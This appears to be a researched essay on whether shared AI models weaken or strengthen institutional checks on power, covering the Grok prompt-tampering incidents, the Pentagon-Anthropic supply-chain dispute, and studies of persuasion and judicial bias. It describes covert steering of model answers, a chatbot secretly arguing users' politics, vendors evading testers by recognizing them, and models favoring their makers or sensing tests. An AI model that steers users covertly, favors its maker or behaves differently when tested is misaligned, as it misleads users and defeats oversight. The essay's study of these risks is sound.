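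On May 14, someone changed Grok's instructions again. For several hours, Grok brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's salary. The next day, xAI said the change was unauthorized and that someone had circumvented its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised to make its reviews stricter, publish Grok's instructions and add round-the-clock monitoring.

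Less than two months later, xAI accidentally reactivated old instructions, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". That update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the chatbot, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

People caught these changes within hours or days, but most were easy to catch. Crashed computers are obvious, and Grok was posting its answers in public. If a vendor changed only how a model answered questions about auditing political donors, each official who asked would see one plausible answer in private. We don't know whether anyone has made such a change, because we only know about the incidents that somebody noticed.

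### Who could steer a model

Vendors already edit system prompts often, mostly for good reasons. For example, Platformer describes a line in the instructions for Anthropic's Claude stating that Trump was president, which the model needed because its training data ended before the 2024 election. A vendor can also adjust a model's inner workings. In 2024 Anthropic found the part of Claude that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified it, after which the model recommended spending $10 to drive across the bridge. The change was obvious, but it shows that a developer can strengthen one chosen idea.

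An insider could act without the company's approval. xAI said this happened in both February and May, though it did not name the person responsible for the May change and outsiders can't verify its account. Even if the account is true, it isn't reassuring, because one employee's edit reached everyone who used the chatbot. Without a shared system, an insider who wanted to mislead a court, a committee and a newspaper would usually have to target each one separately.

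A government could also press a vendor to change its model, which matters most here because checks on power are supposed to restrain the government. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directed federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favor.

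Such a rule could protect against steering by discouraging vendors from hiding partisan judgments in the models they sell to agencies. The order also let vendors meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. But it let the executive decide what counts as neutral, and a vendor that could lose federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers that annoy officials. The order covered only federal agencies' purchases, and a vendor could make a separate version for them. If it adjusted one model for all its customers instead, the executive's preferences would also affect the answers given to courts, legislators and newspapers that used it. Researchers would need to compare models from before and after the order to find out whether this has happened.

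### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon put much more direct pressure on Anthropic. It wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. The department then ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

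Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the Pentagon's reasons. A senior official cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Weights are the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. The official also doubted whether the company would keep its software working, and cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

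Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk if it can manipulate a product to keep it from functioning, whatever the company's motives. Anthropic had argued that it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on systems "trapped in amber". They accepted, in effect, that a vendor's ordinary influence over its model can be a security risk.

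Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits on how customers use its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Supporters of the Pentagon's position stress the danger of depending on a vendor. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a vendor creates uncertainty for military operations if it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. Opponents stress the danger of coercion. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling could turn a law against foreign spying into a way to coerce suppliers. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals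 court that the government could simply decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

The ruling lets the government remove a vendor that might steer its systems, but the government can also use the threat of removal to pressure the vendor. Anthropic's limits were in contracts that the Pentagon could read, so they were very different from a secret change to a model's answers.

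On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Since 2018, the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

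### Values that come with the purchase

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue in a Toronto-led draft that a vendor can influence a government without any dispute or secret change. Developers write documents, sometimes called constitutions, that set out how a model should behave and which requests it should refuse. A government that buys the model gets those values with it. If officials can't adjust them, or don't bother, authority over value judgments shifts from elected politicians to the developer. The draft contrasts this with SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use for international payments. A country that loses access to SWIFT knows it, but a ministry may not notice that its AI model frames a policy question the way the developer prefers.

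This problem arises when models already follow their developers' intentions, so making them follow those intentions more closely would not solve it. The draft acknowledges that customers can often customize a model, and that governments can run openly available models on their own computers. But it predicts that many will keep the defaults, because the leading vendors offer support and contractual guarantees that adapted open models usually lack. Whoever adapts a model must also decide whose values to use.

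The argument is strongest for countries and institutions with little money or technical skill. The Pentagon noticed Anthropic's limits and fought them, but a county court or a small newspaper has far less bargaining power.

### What human institutions could already do

People have steered many institutions from one place before. The table compares some of the older methods with a shared AI model.

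| Who steers | Whose judgments they can change | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Party leaders | Their own party's legislators | Votes are usually public |
| A wire service | Newspapers of every political leaning | Newspapers print the stories |
| A state broadcaster | Anyone who watches or listens | The broadcasts, and usually who controls them |
| An intelligence source | Agencies and the politicians they brief | Very little, because the reports are secret |
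| The vendor of a shared AI model | Every institution that relies on the model | Very little, unless users publish or compare answers |

Organizations could spread information quickly and steer it for partisan ends long before AI. A wire service such as the Associated Press can send the same report to newspapers across a country in minutes. During the 1876 US presidential election, William Henry Smith, who ran the Western Associated Press, used his position to help the Republican candidate, Rutherford Hayes. But newspapers printed the wire service's reports, so Democrats could read them and complain.

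Secrecy also predates AI. The informant Curveball misled intelligence agencies about Iraq without the public knowing he existed. But he needed many interviews, and he couldn't choose which other institutions would rely on his story.

The combination of speed, secrecy and reach is new. A vendor could change its AI's advice as quickly as a wire service sends out a story, keep the change as secret as an intelligence report, and reach institutions that distrust one another's sources. It could also give different users different answers, so a judge and a reporter who compared notes might not find the same suspicious sentence. Party leaders, by contrast, have to tell their members what they want from them, so the members know they are under pressure and can refuse.

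### What limits steering

Using several vendors protects institutions better against deliberate steering than against accidental errors. Rival companies' models may make similar mistakes, but that doesn't give one company control over another's model. Suppose three of five checks always follow one vendor's model, and the other two always follow a rival's model that wrongly approves 10% of unlawful orders. Someone who steers only the first model can get an unlawful order past all five checks at most 10% of the time. A government that could pressure both vendors would not face this obstacle.

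Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, make a similar distinction for courts. They accept that independent judges may choose their own AI tools, but worry about judges throughout the judiciary using one dominant product run by a large technology company.

An institution can also freeze its model by refusing updates, but this only works if it freezes everything else that affects the answers. CrowdStrike's customers could run an older version of its main software, but they could not delay the kind of update that crashed their computers. Similarly, a court that kept an old model could still be affected by changes to the system prompt or to the search tool that supplies documents. Frozen models also go out of date as the law changes, which was part of the appeals court's point about amber.

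A delay may work better than a permanent freeze. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to send updates to a small group of computers first and give customers more control over timing. If courts adopted each new version of a model two weeks after newsrooms did, they would avoid a fault like GPT-4o's, which lasted about five days. The delay would not protect them from a change that nobody noticed in those two weeks.

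Outside testers could look for hidden changes by asking a model the same questions before and after every update. They would find a broad political slant fairly easily, but a narrow change would be much harder to detect. If a vendor altered the answers to one question in 10,000, a tester who asked 1,000 random questions would have about a 10% chance of including an affected one. A 95% chance would require about 30,000 questions. Testers who suspected a particular subject would need far fewer.

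A vendor could also recognize the testers and give them honest answers, much as Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during official tests. To prevent this, testers could send their questions through the institutions' own accounts.

Employees are another obstacle, since some may refuse to make a change or may tell a journalist about it. But managers can overrule employees who notice a problem, as happened with the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o. Changing a system prompt also takes very few people, so there may be few who could refuse.

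### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Steering also fails if people don't change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The researchers built their own chatbot and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, it secretly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

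The eight weeks of covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, though the data are compatible with anything from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The single open conversation moved it 21 points. A more sensitive three-question scale detected a small effect from the covert arguments, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert chatbot had few chances to argue about basic income, which it mentioned in only about 3.4% of conversations. The subject never came up for 40% of the people assigned to it. Even among those it did argue with, the estimated effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. These participants also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder might therefore persuade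 more people but lose customers or get caught.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily change the public's political views in secret, though a one-point shift could still decide a close election. It is less reassuring about officials who ask a model for advice. The chatbot in the experiment had to wait for a chance to influence the user, but a civil servant gives the model that chance by asking whether the audit order is lawful.

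A smaller test by Velez and colleagues comes closer to the civil servant's situation. During the first four weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to favor social media or to give a balanced view. On comparable scales, the favorable version shifted opinions about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert arguments about basic income, and more than half of the effect remained three weeks later. None of the participants in these experiments were officials, who might resist better because they know the law and can read the order themselves. But a busy official may be asking the model precisely to avoid reading the whole file.

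## Could AI make checks more independent than human staffing does?

An official who has an AI model read the file for them takes on that model's mistakes. But the official may lose little independence if the alternative was to accept the view of a party leader, a frightened colleague or the ministry's own lawyer. AI could make checks more independent if it replaced an influence common to several of them with separate ones, or if it helped officials read the evidence themselves.

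### A judge with no career

A model has no political party, university friends or pension to influence its decisions. In experiments, some things that sway judges have not affected models' decisions. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the case described a remorseful defendant and others a defiant one, a difference with no legal relevance. When precedent supported convicting the remorseful defendant, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it 40% of the time.

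The next experiment used a more ordinary dispute. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) asked GPT-5 which state's law applied to a car accident, a question that 61 federal judges had already answered. One state capped the injured passenger's damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while the other allowed the full $750,000. GPT-5 followed the law in all 200 runs, while the judges followed it 52% of the time. The judges erred more often toward full damages. Only 31% applied the cap, although the law required it in 46% of their cases, perhaps because many thought it unjust. GPT-5 did not share this leaning, but the older GPT-4o had a similar one.

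Neither experiment tested the kind of pressure a government puts on officials, and federal judges face less of it than most officials do. Law students who decided the war crimes case behaved much like GPT-4o, so the judges may have differed because of experience rather than loyalty. Strictly following the law also wouldn't protect opposition donors if the minister's party first passed a law allowing them to be audited, but a judge who thought that law unjust might look for a reason to strike it down.

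### Loyalties that models do have

A model may favor the company that made it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favorable each answer was. After adjusting for each model's general tone and how damaging each story was, they found that four companies' models favored their own makers. On a scale from 0 (no favoritism) to 1 (total favoritism), xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. They found no favoritism in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba, and could not tell whether any company had intended its models' favoritism.

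This kind of loyalty is a fairly small threat to checks as a group, because each model favors a different company. A court that uses Claude and a newspaper that uses Grok won't both go easy on Anthropic. A loyalty common to all the models would be worse. Loyalty to the government could be one, because every vendor that sells to the government has contracts to lose by offending it.

Models also resemble one another politically. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that candidates for the Swiss parliament fill in. All 66 fell in a narrow area on the center-left, whichever country they came from. The leading models from 19 families agreed with one another slightly more than politicians from the same party (92.3% compared with 88.6%).

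When Barmettler asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referenda, they moved toward the center and differed more from one another. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98% of the time and Grok 60%, though models may have learned some of the results in training. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48, rejecting progressive and conservative proposals alike. So models don't vote like loyal members of one party, but they also lack an opposition party's motive to look for a minister's faults.

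Models can also pick up judges' prejudices. Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on Trial*, asked models to sentence defendants in real Chinese cases, then changed one legally irrelevant fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex. In the main test, 14 of 15 models showed significant bias overall. When the models treated groups differently, they tended to be more lenient with women and harsher on people with rural household registrations, as earlier research had found human judges to be. The more accurate models tended to be more biased, perhaps because they had learned more from the records of biased courts.

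A small study suggests that models show some human biases more weakly than people do and others more strongly. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models short invented cases, usually ten times each, and compared their answers with published results for people. Three tests looked for the halo effect, in which a person's or company's prestige affects unrelated judgments about them. Another looked for the "virtuous victim" effect, in which people judge someone to be more moral because something bad happened to them.

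| Effect | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Damages against a prestigious company, relative to an ordinary one | 3 times | 1.6 to 3 times |
| Extra prison time for an embezzler who is a doctor, not a receptionist | 8 months | −3 to 13 months |
| Rise in the likelihood of a death sentence (10-point scale) when the expert witness is from Ohio State, not Yale | 1.5 points | 0.1 to 0.6 points |
| Rise in a person's moral rating (9-point scale) after someone breaks their iPad | 0.5 points | 0.5 to 1.9 points |

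The halo effect was smaller in most of the models than in people, but the virtuous victim effect was on average about twice as large. The human figures come from separate studies with somewhat different cases, so the comparison is rough. The models' answers also varied widely from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Flash's awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer several of the other cases.

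These studies support a modest version of the argument. A model lacks an official's personal reasons to yield to pressure, but it may have learned the assumptions that officials share.

### Reading the documents instead of borrowing a conclusion

Many checks copy one another because they lack the staff to do their own analysis. A small newspaper reprints a rival's story, and a judge with too few clerks may rely on whichever lawyer wrote the better brief. AI could reduce this dependence by cutting the staff time needed to read the original documents.

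CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom in California, runs a searchable database called Digital Democracy that uses AI to help track what state lawmakers say, how they vote and who gives them money. In an early analysis of more than a million votes, CalMatters (2024) found that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time. According to the National Press Foundation's *How CalMatters Uses AI to Keep Officials Accountable in State Politics*, the system also produces tip sheets that flag unusual votes and possible conflicts of interest.

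The Almanac lists what the project helped reporter Ryan Sabalow reveal in 2025. Lawmakers had put hundreds of millions of dollars into questionable local projects while the state was short of money. They regularly cut off members of the public who came to testify, and one lawmaker had misled voters for decades about his record as a police officer. Another article showed that lawmakers were still dodging difficult votes a year after CalMatters first exposed the practice, and several promised to do better.

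It is hard to know how much of this work AI made possible, since a database of votes is useful without AI and Sabalow stresses that reporters still need sources. But the work is close to what a legislature's own auditors might do, and people outside the legislature did it.

If many newsrooms used the same tool, they might all miss whatever it missed, but that could still be better than copying one another. In the earlier example of five newspapers, the chance that at least one found the order to audit opposition donors was 67% if all five investigated separately and 20% if four copied the fifth. Suppose instead that all five use one model to choose which documents to read. The model picks out the order half the time, and each reporter who sees it has a 40% chance of recognizing its importance. Each newspaper's chance of finding the order is still 20%, but the chance that at least one does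 is 46%. The shared tool therefore makes the five newspapers less independent than if they investigated separately, but more independent than if four copied the fifth.

There is less evidence about courts. The Los Angeles and Riverside county courts are testing Learned Hand, an AI assistant for judges that uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to HSJ Chronicle's *California Judges Test AI Court Assistant Without Telling Litigants*. Riverside has a $10,000 agreement to try it, mostly for research memos in civil and probate cases. The company behind it says it tests for bias and accuracy, but it has not published the results. The trial in Pakistan showed that an assistant can help courts resolve more cases, but it did not show that judges became less dependent on anyone else's view.

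### Asking the person first

An institution can also protect its independence through the order in which it asks for opinions. The usual arrangement shows an official the model's answer and lets the official accept or reject it. A hybrid confirmation tree keeps the two judgments separate:

1. A person and a model each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
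3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, derive its accuracy. If each person is right with probability h, the model is right with probability m, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right with probability

hm + h²(1 − m) + h(1 − h)m.

The three terms cover the cases where the first person and the model are both right, where only the first person is right and the second person agrees, and where only the model is right and the second person agrees. If each person is right 80% of the time and the model is right 90% of the time, the tree is right 92.8% of the time, compared with 89.6% for a majority vote among three people. The tree needs a second person in only 26% of cases.

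The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a three-person majority on six sets of real judgments, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts. It also used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. It was less accurate than the machine alone on all six sets, so its main advantage is that a person always approves the result.

In five of the same six data sets, two people agreed with each other more than a person and a machine did, after allowing for chance, so a machine was a more independent second opinion than another person. The exception was predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, the task closest to a court's work. Only one of the six machines was a language model. The others were image classifiers or statistical formulas, which may resemble people less than a model trained on human writing does.

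*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, and by about 4.5 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

The tree did better because people who disagree with a model tend to keep their own answer. When the model was right and the person had disagreed, the person switched only 34% of the time, while a second person who judged separately agreed with the model 71% of the time. But the same tendency helps when the model is wrong. People then kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person rejected the model's mistake only 47% of the time, probably because cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too.

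A procedure that improves average accuracy can therefore make checks more likely to fail together. Suppose five offices use the same model, and it wrongly approves the minister's order. In each office, a reviewer working alone would object 60% of the time, independently of the other offices. The table uses the rates Berger and colleagues measured.

| Rule in each office | One office stops the order | All five miss it |
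|---|---|---|
| The reviewer sees the model's advice and can overrule it | 48% | 4% |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 28% | 19% |
| The reviewer judges separately, and one objection is enough | 60% | 1% |

The first row is probably too favorable to AI advice, because it assumes that reviewers form their own view before they see the advice.

The third rule keeps the separate judgments but drops the tiebreaker, so it produces more false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly objects to 10% of lawful orders and the model to 5%, independently, about 15% of lawful orders would draw an objection. An office could limit the damage by sending any order that draws an objection to a court or an ombudsman instead of blocking it. The office could also keep the tree and set the model to object more readily. Berger and colleagues show that if the model flags every case, one person's objection settles the case.

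None of these rules removes fear. If the model objects and both officials are afraid of the minister, the second official will break the tie in the minister's favor. A written record of the model's objection might still help a court or a newspaper later, if the minister couldn't delete it. The tree also requires people who can do the work unaided. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone did barely better than chance, and giving them AI advice with an explanation sometimes worked better than the tree.

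### What a second vendor adds

Different checks could use different models, and one check could use several. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, tested the use of more than one model in a study of 247 people who each wrote two short essays. Some wrote alone, some had help from either Claude or ChatGPT, and some had help from both, with each model in a different role. For example, one model might suggest counterarguments while the other checked the logic.

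On a scale where higher numbers mean more similar ideas, people who wrote alone scored 0.735, those with one model 0.748 and those with two 0.737. The second model seems to have removed most of the added similarity, although the difference between one model and two was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.065). The two models came from different companies and were also given different roles, and the experiment can't separate these effects. If the roles caused most of the reduction, an institution could get much of the benefit from one vendor's model by changing the model's instructions. The second model did not improve the essays, and more of the people who had two reported feeling overwhelmed or confused.

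On legal questions with a clear answer, asking a second vendor's model may not provide a second point of view. In the car accident case, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the same outcome as GPT-5 in every run, which is reassuring when both are right. The Swiss models differed more on referenda, where there is no correct answer.

Using different models can help even if their errors are correlated. If five offices always follow one model that misses 5% of unlawful orders, all five fail together on 5% of those orders. If they instead use five equally accurate models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, all five fail together on 1.7%, assuming a beta-binomial distribution. Giving the models different information can also help. For example, a newspaper can give its model an interview with a whistleblower that no other check's model has seen.

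A second subscription may be cheap, but comparing answers and maintaining two systems takes a lot of time. Dependence on one vendor can also grow without anyone choosing it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) found that models writing software tend to choose their own company's services. The bias reached 39 percentage points when the models worked as agents, and some early choices persisted in as many as 90% of later files, even in parts of the software that didn't depend on them. A court that let a vendor's model build its case management system might find it expensive to leave that vendor.

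### Running the same case again

Researchers can routinely have a model sentence the same defendant a hundred times, changing one fact each time and keeping no memory of earlier answers. Hu and colleagues built 177,100 versions of case facts from 1,100 court documents to test 65 characteristics of defendants, victims, judges and procedures. No comparable test of human judges is possible because they can't forget their earlier answers, so a prejudice that every judge in a country shares could last for decades without anyone measuring it.

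Tests of models might help reveal such prejudices. If models trained on human writing and court records punish rural defendants more harshly, researchers have a reason to look for the same pattern in the courts. But as Posner and Saran point out, running one model many times measures how stable that model is and can't replace the judgments of many judges. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time looks reliable to anyone who doesn't know the right answer.

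A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Barmettler found that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it voted on the referenda. Some models' votes depended on the language of the question. Mistral's model gave the same answer in all four Swiss national languages on only half the referenda, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. A court that tested a model in German could therefore get different advice in French.

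Models may also detect that they are being tested. In at least 23 answers in the corporate loyalty study, two Claude models suggested that the user might be testing them, for example with invented documents. The newest models showed the least favoritism toward their makers, but Finke and Casper could not tell whether this was real progress or a better ability to detect tests.

### Who has a reason to do this?

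AI will make checks more independent only if officials form their own view before they see the model's output, and different checks use different models, instructions or sources of evidence. Outsiders also need enough access to test the models and publish what they find, and objections have to reach someone who can act on them.

Newspapers have the best reason to meet these conditions because they compete for exclusive stories. An opposition party that controls a legislative committee also gains by asking questions that the government's model doesn't generate.

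Courts and government offices have weaker incentives. They mostly buy AI to save time, but to judge separately, an official has to do the work before consulting the AI, and sometimes a second official has to repeat it. An office that chose an unusual vendor would pay the full cost, while most of the benefit would go to citizens who would never know that it had caught something other offices missed. The federal purchasing deals for all three branches make the common vendors even cheaper.

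Buyers could demand published tests, but a court with a $10,000 trial agreement has little bargaining power. Larger buyers have more, but the largest is usually the government that the checks are supposed to restrain.
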